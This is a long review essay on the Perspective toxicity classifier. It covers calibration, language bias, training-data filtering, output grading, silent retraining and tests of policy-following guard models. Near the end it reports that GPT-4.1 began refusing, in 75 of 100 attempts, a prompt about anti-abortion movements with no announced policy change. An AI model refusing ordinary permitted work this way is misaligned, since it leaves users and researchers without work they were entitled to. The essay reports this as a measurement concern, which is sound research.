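Anyone who uses Perspective's scores as measurements needs to know whether they are calibrated, meaning that each score matches how often comments with that score are toxic. If they are, 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 are toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, describe the scores as calibrated, while Hartmann and colleagues say they are not.

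Both could be right, because calibration depends on how common toxic comments are. Suppose that a score *s* is accurate on the half-toxic data that Jigsaw used to normalise the scores, and that another site differs only in having a share *π* of toxic comments. The probability that a comment with that score is toxic is then

*sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *π*)).

| Score | Half of comments toxic | 8% toxic | 1% toxic |
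|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 44% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 50% |

A political scientist who counts every post above 0.5 as toxic could therefore greatly overestimate the prevalence of toxicity. Correcting the scores requires knowing that prevalence, which may be what the researcher is trying to measure. Moderators who use the scores to order a queue don't have this problem, because the correction never changes the order.

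The formula also assumes that toxic comments look much the same in every source, and that harmless ones do too. This is plausible for two newspapers' comment sections, but less so for a newspaper and a collection of novels.

### Insults and incivility in politics

Some researchers studying public debate used the toxicity score to measure toxicity as Jigsaw defines it. Others used the identity attack score as a proxy for hate speech, and usually acknowledged that the two are different. Hartmann and colleagues object most to studies that set out to measure hate speech or political incivility but use the toxicity score without mentioning that it measures something else.

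Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) tested how well the score works as a measure of political incivility. They compared it with human coding of tweets by members of the US Congress. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 is calculated from precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.33 would mean that two thirds of the flagged tweets were civil and that Perspective missed two thirds of the uncivil ones. If recall were 90%, precision would be about 20%. Either way, the scores cannot replace human coders in deciding whether a particular tweet is uncivil.

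It is harder to tell how much information the scores contain. Flagging every tweet gives an F1 of 2*π*/(1 + *π*), where *π* is the share of uncivil tweets. If 20% of the tweets were uncivil, this would equal Perspective's 0.33. If only 2% were uncivil, it would be 0.04, and Perspective's 0.33 would be a considerable improvement.

*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective with human ratings of news and also found it inadequate. VentureBeat's *AI displays bias and inflexibility in civility detection, study finds* (2021) explains that incivility is subtler than toxicity. For example, "My opponent has never let the facts trouble her" is contemptuous but contains no rude words for a classifier to recognise.

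Some evidence supports using Perspective as a research instrument. In *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility* (Hopp, Vargo and colleagues, 2020), people estimated how often they were uncivil when discussing politics online. Those who admitted to more incivility also tended to write posts that Perspective rated as uncivil. Two of the four researchers, Dixon and Thain, had helped to create the Wikipedia classifier that Perspective grew out of, so this was not an independent test. But the result is plausible, because errors in rating individual posts can cancel out when a researcher averages many posts by the same person.

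Hartmann and colleagues criticise Frimer and colleagues (2023), who reported that incivility was rising among American politicians on Twitter, for using the toxicity score without acknowledging the mismatch between toxicity and incivility. A low F1 does not refute that finding, since a poor measure can still detect a rise if it makes the same mistakes every year. But if politicians began to tweet more about violent crime, for instance, their scores might rise even if they were no ruder to one another. Having people code a few hundred tweets from each year for incivility would be a reasonable check.

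Another option is to measure incivility in two ways. Motte studied tweets by all members of Congress from June 2017 to December 2022. He relied mainly on Perspective but also had a language model classify each tweet, using a definition written for politics that excluded respectful criticism. If both measures show the same pattern, Jigsaw's definition is less likely to be the cause of that pattern.

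Researchers kept using Perspective even when they had language models available. In May 2026, Singh, Menczer and colleagues published a study of posts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. They used a language model to identify each post's political alignment and checked its answers against human judgements, but used Perspective to score toxicity.

### Why Germans looked ruder than Italians

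Comparisons between countries can go wrong if a classifier treats their languages differently. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, scored about 2.7 million tweets from European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. To test whether German speakers were ruder, the researchers machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median German tweet scored 0.085 higher than its translation. Translating Italian tweets made almost no difference to their scores.

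Machine translation may soften insults, which would also lower the English scores. To check, the researchers started with Italian tweets and translated them into both German and English. The German versions still scored higher.

Nogara and colleagues also compared German and English summaries of the same 12,279 Wikipedia articles, and again the German scores were higher. This is especially good evidence of a fault, because encyclopaedia summaries are rarely rude in any language. The German scores were also oddly distributed. The ten most common values, measured to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the total, whereas no value was common in the other languages. The researchers could not find the cause because they had no access to the model.

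To see how much this mattered, they imagined a site that removed every tweet scoring above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, it would remove about ten times as many of the vaccine tweets in German as in English translation. The gap between a tweet's German and English scores correlated strongly with its German score (0.9), but this is weak evidence that the bias grows with the score, because the German score is part of the gap and a high correlation was almost inevitable.

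Several published findings are open to doubt as a result. Nogara and colleagues mention a study of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory, which found German messages more toxic than English ones, and a study of the far-right platform Dissenter, where "deutschland.de" was the second most toxic domain. These findings may still be true, but nobody can now check whether the versions of Perspective used in those studies had the same fault that Nogara and colleagues found in scores they collected in 2022 and 2023.

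Perspective can also score text in other languages too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. A researcher comparing the three languages might conclude that Germans were the rudest and Hindi speakers the politest, when the scores mostly reflected how Perspective handled each language.

### Toxicity scores and mental health stigma

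A toxicity score can also fail as a measure of a related harm. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 470 news excerpts and Reddit posts about six conditions, including schizophrenia, autism and alcoholism. Two psychology professors and two doctoral students judged that 87 of them expressed stigma.

Toxicity scores were almost unrelated to these judgements. The correlation was 0.064, which is not statistically significant, and the AUC was 0.60, where random guessing would give 0.5. A writer can stigmatise people without insulting them, for example by dismissing ADHD as "an excuse" or by politely saying that someone who used to drink heavily should stay away from the children.

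The scores came from one of Unitary's open classifiers, not Perspective. That classifier was trained on Jigsaw's data, so Perspective might well do no better, but the study does not show this. The texts were also unusually difficult. The researchers deliberately added cases on which models disagreed, and at first the annotators often disagreed about whether a text was stigmatising.

In 24 of the 87 texts, people directed the stigma at themselves, as when someone described "shame and guilt" about alcoholism. No toxicity classifier should detect this kind of stigma, because a moderator would have no reason to remove such a post. The low correlation is therefore a problem for a researcher who wants to measure stigma, but not for a site that wants to remove abuse.

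### Removing toxic pages from training data

Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, some of them abusive. Welbl and colleagues tested whether removing the abusive pages makes a model less likely to write abuse. They used Perspective to filter C4, a large collection of web text, at three thresholds, and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each version. They then gave the models the openings of sentences and had them write 25 continuations of each. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5:

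| Training text | Pages kept | After harmless openings | After toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Pages scoring above 0.2 removed | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Pages scoring above 0.1 removed | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Pages scoring above 0.05 removed | 22% | 17% | 41% |

The filters worked, but they removed far more than abuse. Only 0.6% of the pages in C4 scored 0.5 or higher, partly because its creators had already removed pages containing listed obscenities or slurs. Even the mildest of the three filters removed 15% of the pages, so about 96% of what it removed scored below 0.5, meaning those pages were more likely harmless than toxic by Perspective's estimate.

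Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that the documentation did not mention. If that limit applied here, the filters would also have missed any abuse after the first few sentences of a page.

Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the models' output, and these ratings broadly confirmed that the methods for reducing toxicity worked. But once a model was much less toxic, people often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that some of its output still received. Such disagreement is to be expected when toxic text becomes rare.

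The filtered models also became worse at predicting ordinary text. They worsened most on text in marginalised groups' dialects and text about those groups, including positive text. This fits toxicity classifiers' known bias against identity terms and some dialects.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar loss with other methods. They tried four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. One was to train it further on harmless comments, and the others steered or filtered its output. All four relied on the human labels in the Civil Comments data.

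The researchers measured the damage to the model by its perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts a text less accurately. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words. One steering method roughly doubled perplexity on tweets in white-aligned English but multiplied it by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

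The damage increased with the strength of the method. Perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on white-aligned English before any changes, and almost 400 times as high under the strongest setting of another method. That setting would make a model useless to many people, so the ratio is better evidence of the problem's direction than of its usual size.

Perplexity is an abstract measure, so Xu and colleagues also had crowd workers compare the models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2. The altered models wrote worse continuations of tweets in African American English, most often by drifting off topic. Training on news comments, which probably contain little of the dialect, may have caused some of this.

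Hartmann and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues as evidence that filtering with Perspective removes minority speech from training text. But Xu and colleagues altered a finished model and did not filter its original training text, so Welbl and colleagues' work is better evidence for that claim.

Removing toxic text from the training data may not be the best way to get a polite model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different mixtures of clean web text and posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. Models trained on more toxic text were more toxic at first, but they were easier to make less toxic afterwards without harming their other abilities. This may be because a model trained on plenty of abuse represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it without suppressing much else.

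This helps only developers who carry out the later step, since someone who released the model straight after its initial training would have ended up with a worse model. All three studies also used models that are tiny by current standards, so they do not show how large the effects would be today.

### Grading what language models write

Welbl and colleagues took their test from RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. It contains 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, each cut in two so that the first part serves as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and Perspective scores them. Researchers then report the average of each prompt's highest score, or the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

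Both measures describe the worst of a model's 25 continuations of each prompt, which magnifies the effect of false alarms. If Perspective wrongly flagged 2% of harmless continuations, and these mistakes were independent, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have at least one continuation flagged for 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, of prompts.

The test also creates some false alarms. Welbl and colleagues noticed that stopping after a fixed number of tokens could cut off the last word of a continuation, turning "assistant" into "ass". They recommended longer samples without incomplete sentences, and found that Perspective tended to agree better with people on longer text.

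Rauh et al. examine the larger question of whether Perspective measures the right thing. Their six characteristics of harmful text concern:

- how the test defines harm, and where that definition comes from
- whether the harm lies in demeaning a group, giving it fewer resources or serving it less well
- whether a single output is harmful or only a pattern across many
- the surrounding text, the application and the society in which people use the model
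- whether the harm falls on the reader, the people described, the apparent author or society
- which demographic groups the test covers, and how it identifies them.

Their case study of Perspective focuses on the definition, the context and the person harmed. Researchers who use Perspective can't change Jigsaw's definition, which is about readers who might leave a discussion. But 14 of the 17 tests of language models that Rauh et al. reviewed cover harm to the people a text describes. A chatbot that politely argued that women make poor engineers might drive no readers away but still demean women.

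Rauh et al. show why context matters with the example "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." The second sentence sounds like a call for murder if a test scores it alone. Rauh et al. also doubt that toxicity scores mean much for text very different from online comments. Books had a higher average toxicity score than news or Wikipedia in one of DeepMind's collections, but a novel can include a foul-mouthed villain without being abusive.

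Scoring each text separately also can't reveal harmful patterns across texts. If a model always calls doctors "he", no single sentence is objectionable, and Perspective would rate them all as harmless. Finding such patterns requires other tests, but testing for insults is still necessary. For example, a company releasing a homework helper needs to know how often the product swears at children.

### When the same text got a new score

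Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, so the same text could get different scores in different years. It announced some changes in an online group but said it could not announce them all. Researchers had no way to request an earlier version.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts that had been scored as toxic in 2020 were now scored as harmless, and 232 had gone from harmless to toxic. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, though its own counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

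The team then rescored text from the 37 language models in HELM. HELM's maintainers had scored each model's output when they added the model, so they had used different versions of Perspective for different models. Rescoring changed the share of outputs rated toxic for 13 models and the toxicity ranking of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd.

The model made that jump even though its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models were close together, and those from 17th to 34th place all had shares between 8.3% and 10.1%. HELM based each share on about 5,000 continuations, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.8 percentage points either way, so the order in the middle of the table meant little even before Jigsaw's retraining. The least toxic models, most of them from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues work, stayed near the top.

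Retraining caused more trouble for researchers who were developing ways to make models less toxic. They often copied other methods' results from earlier papers instead of rescoring the text. If Perspective had since begun giving the same text lower scores, a new method would look better than it was. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of one such method, UDDIA, months after its publication. Its average highest toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% for the same text, and it did less well against other methods once the team had scored them all with the same version of Perspective.

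Jigsaw had reason to update Perspective, because slurs and coded insults change, and the newer scores may well be more accurate. It could have avoided most of the problem by numbering the versions and keeping old ones available. Researchers could also have avoided much of it by recording the date of each query and rescoring any text they wanted to compare.

### One tool that filters, labels and grades

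Using Perspective both to filter a model's training text and to grade the model creates a further problem. Suppose Perspective wrongly rates a dialect as toxic. Filtering then removes many harmless pages in that dialect, so the model rarely writes it. The model's toxicity score improves partly because the dialect is missing, but the developer can't see this because the same error affects both the filtering and the grading.

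Welbl and colleagues say they chose Perspective as their filter because it most closely matched the classifier used to score the results. That is a sensible way to lower the score, but it makes the score weaker evidence that the model has improved. When they filtered the model's output instead of its training text, they used a separate classifier to avoid this overlap, but it was only partly separate because they had trained it on Jigsaw's Civil Comments data.

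According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers have also used Perspective's scores to label datasets, trained classifiers on those labels and then evaluated the classifiers with Perspective. A classifier would score worse on such a test for correcting Perspective's mistakes than for copying them.

Replacing Perspective may not solve the problem. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained an open toxicity classifier and used it in a study of 89.6 million tweets. They report that it outperformed Perspective on the Civil Comments test data. But Jigsaw's annotators labelled that data, so a better result shows closer agreement with those annotators, not greater accuracy on tweets. Others can at least keep a copy of the open classifier and repeat the study.

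Hartmann and colleagues argue that using one tool throughout amplifies its errors. They acknowledge that they did not measure this amplification and are drawing on separate studies of filtering, labelling and grading. Human raters in the study by Welbl and colleagues agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, so the better scores reflected a real improvement as well as any mistakes shared by the filter and the grader. Human ratings of even a few hundred outputs are therefore a valuable check on a model that Perspective has both filtered and graded.

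### The case for Perspective, and the archive

Most researchers who used Perspective had no better tool available. The alternative academic classifiers did worse on random tweets in all eight languages of the larger Twitter study, though Perspective also did poorly. Human coders would have been more accurate, but few research groups could pay people to read millions of posts.

Jigsaw was also more open than most companies. It published descriptions of its models and advice on thresholds, reported that its early classifiers were biased against identity terms, and then held a public competition to reduce that bias. Hartmann and colleagues admit that this openness made Perspective's faults unusually easy to find. The amount of criticism is therefore not evidence that Perspective was worse than commercial rivals that outsiders can't examine as closely.

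After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat a study by sending it the same texts again. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released an archive of its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including Civil Comments, RealToxicityPrompts and HateCheck. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recorded the time of each query because Perspective had no public version numbers.

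The archive gives developers of new classifiers a fixed set of scores to compare with their own. Many of the datasets also have human labels, so researchers can calculate how often annotators called a text toxic when Perspective scored it at 0.7, and how much this varied between datasets. The archive contains identifiers that link each score to the original dataset, but it leaves out the texts to respect the datasets' licences and avoid spreading abuse. Some of the original texts will disappear as users delete their posts.

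Researchers can't use the archive to recover the scores Perspective gave in earlier years. A researcher who doubts a result from 2019 can check it only if the original team kept its scores. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its past models and annotation guidelines, and would like it to help fund a successor or hand the project to an organisation that can maintain it. Meta made a similar transfer in 2022, when it handed Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, to the non-profit MLCommons.

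For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open models whose versions researchers can record. They also advise against using the same tool to label training data and to evaluate the models trained on it. This advice will take some work to follow, because they found no existing classifier that both has fixed, citable versions and comes with a clear statement of what it measures and where it stops being valid.

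## Tests of classifiers that are given a policy, a context or a group of judges

Developers have tried to address the criticism by giving classifiers features that Perspective lacked. A guard model receives a written policy with each text, so each site can use its own definition of abuse. Jury learning lets a site choose whose judgement the classifier predicts. Other designs add information about the conversation or are built on data collected for a single task.

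### How a guard model reads a policy

An ordinary classifier has to infer its annotators' rules from thousands of labelled examples, so a site that changes its rules needs to collect new labels and retrain the classifier. A guard model is given the rules as a written policy, so the site only has to edit that policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open model that takes a policy and a text, reasons in writing about how the policy applies to the text, and then gives a verdict.

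No single toxicity threshold suited both the children's game and the political forum, but each could have its own policy. The game's policy might ban all swearing and insults, while the forum's might allow both but ban threats and claims that a group of people is inferior. A guard model that followed these policies would flag the comment "The minister is a lying bastard and should resign" for the game and pass it for the forum.

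Google's ShieldGemma produces a score by comparing how strongly it favours "Yes" and "No" as the answer to whether the text breaks the policy. If *y* and *n* are its raw scores for the two words, the result is

score = *e*^*y* / (*e*^*y* + *e*^*n*).

The comment about the minister would get 0.82 under the game's policy with invented raw scores of 2 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No". It would get 0.12 under the forum's policy with invented scores of −1 for "Yes" and 1 for "No".

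Meta's Llama Guard 3 instead returns "safe" or "unsafe" and a hazard category. An operator can put a different policy in the prompt, but Meta trained the model on a fixed list of categories. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) therefore treats it as a model that a new policy cannot steer.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under all of them. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger version and 43.6% for the smaller one, compared with about 32% for the general models they were built from. These scores are less bad than they look, because a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right for only 48% of texts if its errors were independent.

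### Whether the verdict follows the policy

A guard model could ignore the policy and still do well on many tests by applying a general standard of harm learned in training, because texts that break one policy often break others too. A better test keeps the text the same and changes the policy.

In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three language models label 600 random Civil Comments posts under four published definitions of hate speech. Switching definitions changed 2.9% to 5.0% of the labels, depending on the model. Rewording a definition while keeping its meaning changed 1.4% to 2.2%, so wording alone doesn't explain the effect of switching definitions.

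These percentages understate the effect, because few of the comments were hateful under any definition. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, labelled about 2 comments (0.3%) hateful under one definition and about 17 (2.8%) under another. A political scientist's estimate of how common hate speech is could therefore be roughly nine times as high under one definition as under another.

The models also followed concrete rules. One news item described about a dozen people demonstrating outside a high school. All three models changed their answers when the definition of a protest required at least 50 participants instead of three, and they cited the minimum of 50. Switching definitions of protest changed 39.5% to 47.1% of labels. But Mamaev and colleagues had deliberately included borderline protests, so this doesn't prove that models follow rules about protests better than rules about hate.

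Giving a model a definition can change its answers without making them more accurate. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) gave models the definition that came with each of four hate speech datasets and checked whether this improved their agreement with the dataset's labels. Most were decision models, which choose from a list of answers instead of writing text. The definitions changed between 2.8% and 28% of the decision models' predictions. Across all 28 comparisons, agreement clearly improved in eight, clearly worsened in eight and showed no clear change in the other 12. In one comparison where agreement worsened, the definition corrected 7% of a model's answers but changed 14% from right to wrong.

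In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of the same name on contradictory examples so that it would learn to interpret policies instead of memorising one. They report that it matches or beats much larger models in seven areas of harm. But when Paschalides and colleagues gave the datasets' definitions to a compressed version of the model, its agreement with the labels surprisingly fell on three of the four datasets.

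This may be partly due to the annotators. Röttger and colleagues found that people given only a short definition tend to fall back on their own opinions, so a model that applied the definition faithfully could disagree with them more. For one of the datasets, the researchers also had to borrow a definition from earlier work. The experiment is good evidence that adding a definition does not reliably make models reproduce existing labels, but weaker evidence that models misread definitions.

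In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) looked for a built-in notion of harm that resists instructions. They first asked two small, older models to remove or allow each of 500 tweets without giving them a policy. They then gave the models either a permissive policy, which removed only explicit dehumanisation, or a strict one, which removed all slurs and offensive language. They report that the policies changed only 48% to 73% of the initial verdicts that conflicted with them.

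Barreto and colleagues' method exaggerates models' resistance to policies. It counts every tweet that a model removed by default as a conflict with the permissive policy, even if the tweet was dehumanising and the policy required its removal. It also counts harmless tweets that a model allowed as conflicts with the strict policy. After further training on the strict policy, one model changed its verdict on at least 75% of the hateful and offensive tweets it had been allowing, but on only 5% of the inoffensive ones. Barreto and colleagues report this as a success rate of 21%, although it is roughly what the policy requires.

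Tests with regulatory rules provide stronger evidence. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that kept personal data for 400 days when a rule required deletion within 90. A guard model correctly flagged the case, but it also flagged it when the researchers deleted the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one. Some of the tested models never receive the rule, so their failure is unsurprising. But Latent Policy Guard does receive it, and it identified the relevant clause in 91% to 95% of cases. It still rarely changed its verdict when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one.

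A model's ability to cite the right rule is therefore poor evidence that its verdict depends on that rule. This matters for *AdaGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model for custom policies and reports that the model names exactly the right rules in 70.72% of cases. The paper also tests the model on DynaBench, but Sadhu and colleagues found that a simple word-counting model could separate violations from acceptable cases in that benchmark almost perfectly without seeing any policy.

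Models that reasoned step by step did better in the rule-swapping tests. Reasoning may help gpt-oss-safeguard in the same way, though it also makes the model slower. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in image classifiers, which often recognise risky pictures but do not consistently change their verdict when the policy changes.

### A platform's own rules on real posts

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. The researchers labelled the posts themselves under Bluesky's policy, which runs to about 3,000 words, and gave the models that policy. These are some of the results for the 1,000 posts they chose at random:

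| System | Policy supplied | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Bluesky's | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 | Bluesky's | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 9% | 42% | 0.14 |
| Bluesky's existing moderation | Not applicable | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Llama Guard 4 did better when given Bluesky's policy, but still much worse than Llama 4, the general model it was built from. Shieldstral, a guard model designed to accept custom policies, had an F1 of only 0.13 because it flagged about a third of the random posts. General models did better here than specialised ones, which developers might not expect when looking for the safer choice.

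Only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, so each recall figure is based on about 27 posts. The violations also included pornography and self-harm, and many posts contained images, so this tested more than toxicity detection. Gemini's precision of 55% is much higher than GPT-5.1's on random tweets, but hateful tweets were far rarer than violations on Bluesky.

The researchers conclude that the best models outperform Bluesky's existing system, and by F1 they do. But nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were within the rules, so it would be better suited to alerting moderators than to deleting posts automatically.

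Detailed rules helped the general models. Adding exceptions and enforcement instructions to the names and descriptions of the labels roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Even so, two models given the full 3,000-word policy could disagree about whether a post was rude or acceptable. Two of the researchers also often disagreed when they reviewed a sample of these cases, preferring the same decision in only 40% of them.

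A site can also explain its policy through past decisions. Gemini did almost as well with typical examples of each violation (F1 0.59) as with the full written policy, but the examples made it nearly three times as expensive to run. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a classifier that looks up similar past cases and takes a vote among their labels, so moderators can change the policy by editing the collection of cases. This might suit volunteers who find it easier to recognise a bad comment than to write a rule against it.

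### Rules that depend on who is speaking

A policy can depend on facts that the text does not contain. For example, it might allow members of a group to use a reclaimed slur, but a guard model that receives only the post cannot determine who wrote it.

Chance and Chang tested nine moderation systems and language models on the 300 posts containing slurs from the study of Black, queer and female annotators. Every system agreed poorly with the annotators, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30. But the annotators had been asked to assume that the post's author belonged to the group, while the prompts, as the researchers describe them, defined the task without mentioning the author. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from this missing information.

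The researchers then added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which is still below the 0.74 that a program would have scored by labelling every post as reclaimed, since about 59% of the posts were. The new sentence lowered the average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It may have helped the model tell them apart a little, but it also made the model more lenient towards abuse.

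Explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved GPT-4o's results but worsened Llama 3's. The models also began to repeat words from the definitions in their explanations, whichever answer they gave. Most of the systems were old or small by current standards, so newer ones might do better. A more informative test would give a model the same posts with and without a true description of the author, the target and the earlier comments. Majumdar and colleagues did not supply threads either, and they acknowledge that this matters especially for deciding whether a reply is rude.

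Describing the author raises again the privacy problem that Díaz and colleagues identified, because a site that made an exception for gay users would have to ask about their sexuality or guess it. Many sites also send text to another company for checking. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* already raises concerns about this practice, and a personal profile attached to each comment would reveal far more. A site could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, but it would still have to store the information.

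Some context is much less sensitive, such as the thread, which the site already displays. A forum for drag performers could also state in its policy that members insult one another affectionately. The model would then have information about the community without anyone's gender or sexuality being identified, but it would treat a harasser who joins the forum as leniently as any other member.

A classifier could also flag cases where it lacks the facts to apply a rule. Mamaev and colleagues let their models answer "indeterminate", and the models did so for 8.6% to 63.2% of the protest reports, depending on the model and how much information the definition required. On a forum, comments labelled "indeterminate" could go to a moderator who can read the thread.

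### Choosing a jury

Gordon and several colleagues from the study of annotator disagreement proposed a different remedy in *Jury Learning* (2022). Their model learns from individual annotators' labels to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. A site specifies the make-up of a jury, such as half women and a quarter Black people. The program then picks matching annotators, predicts their votes and combines them into a verdict.

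If each wheelchair user has an 85% chance of calling the comment "I'd rather be dead than in a wheelchair" toxic, and each other person has a 20% chance, a jury of 12 with one wheelchair user would be expected to cast about three votes for "toxic", so the comment would stay up. A jury with eight wheelchair users would be expected to cast 7.6, and the comment would probably come down. With a jury, the site has to decide openly how much weight to give wheelchair users, a decision that stays hidden when the site uses the majority vote of whichever annotators happened to be hired.

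The researchers tested the method with content moderators, who each chose a jury for their community. These juries were diverse and changed 14% of the verdicts compared with a standard classifier. The choice of jury therefore matters, but the result does not show that the changed verdicts were better or that users would be happier with them. The researchers also asked ordinary users whether they considered the juries legitimate. This is useful to know because a site may need its users to accept decisions they dislike.

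Jury learning predicts jurors' votes from existing annotations, so its predictions are likely to be worst for groups with few annotators in the data. A survey of Americans, for example, can't be used to form a jury of Danish pensioners. Members of a group also disagree among themselves, so two juries with the same make-up could reach different verdicts. Juries, like descriptive labels, are better suited to a site that wants to reflect its users' opinions than to one that enforces a fixed rule.

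### Definitions and datasets made for one job

A dataset builder can avoid some of these problems by deciding what the labels are for before collecting any text. Khurana and colleagues (2022) break a definition of hate speech into five parts that a builder can set separately. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* applies them to a dataset about sexual minorities. The last column adds an invented example, a charity's forum for older people:

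| Part of the definition | Dataset about sexual minorities | Forum for older people |
|---|---|---|
| Target group | People attacked for their sexual orientation | People attacked for their age |
| Social status of the group | Dominant groups excluded | Only older people covered |
| Perpetrator | Not recorded | Any member |
| Negative reference | A stereotype, group characteristic or slur | Any insult or stereotype about age |
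| Likely consequence | Insult, or incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination | A member feels unwelcome |

Writing the definition this way makes omissions easier to spot and shows other researchers where two datasets differ, even if both use the label "hate speech". *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that models' answers differed more when the definitions had different elements, such as when one covered implicit hate and another listed exceptions.

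Paschalides and colleagues had models answer a separate question for each part of the definition, such as whether a text was abusive and whether it targeted people for their identity. Compared with asking a single question, this clearly improved results in six of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. Splitting the question helped one model that had called almost every comment hateful, because the model often recognised that an abusive comment did not attack anyone's identity.

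Errors add up when a model judges each criterion separately. If a text must meet two criteria to count as hateful, and the model recognises each one 90% of the time independently, it will find only 81% of the hateful texts. With three criteria, it will find 73%. Separate answers can still help a moderator see why the model flagged a comment, but they don't guarantee a better verdict.

Data for a particular job can be more useful than a better prompt. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* introduces 8,000 tweets labelled for six categories drawn from platforms' guidelines: conflictual language, profanity, sexual content, drugs, self-harm and spam. Models trained on these tweets outperformed general models such as GPT-4o by 10% to 15%. GPT-4o is now outdated, so the gap may have narrowed. One of the trained models, with 355 million parameters, was only about 2% less accurate than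 the best, which had 8 billion.

The dataset still does not suit every platform. Its annotators were crowd workers, not moderators, and they disagreed so often about hate speech that the researchers merged it with other conflictual language. A forum that allows personal insults but bans racism would need to separate the two categories again. About half of the tweets are sensitive, so the forum would also need to test the classifier on a random sample of its own posts.

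### Who writes the policy and who can check it

Whoever writes a guard model's prompt decides what counts as toxic, as Jigsaw did for Perspective. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that relying on such models could weaken communities that govern themselves. Volunteers now learn their community's norms by discussing difficult cases. If a model decides those cases, the volunteers may lose that expertise and may start rewriting rules to suit the model instead of the members. The company that made the model can also give it instructions that take priority over the site's policy.

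Neumann and colleagues did not test these effects, but they are plausible, especially where moderators keep the prompt secret to make it harder to evade. A site can reduce the danger by publishing its policy and letting users appeal to a person. It would be more open than Perspective was, since users could read the rule and argue about it.

Running the same prompt again can give different results. When Mamaev and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 again on 182 protest and assassination reports, it reproduced only 91.8% of its earlier labels. Hosted models can also change without notice, as Perspective did. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 refused a prompt about anti-abortion movements in 75 of 100 attempts, although it had not refused it before and OpenAI had announced no policy change. GPT-4.1 was refusing to write about a subject,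 not moderating content, but a hosted classifier could change in the same way. Researchers therefore need to record the model version and the date along with the policy.

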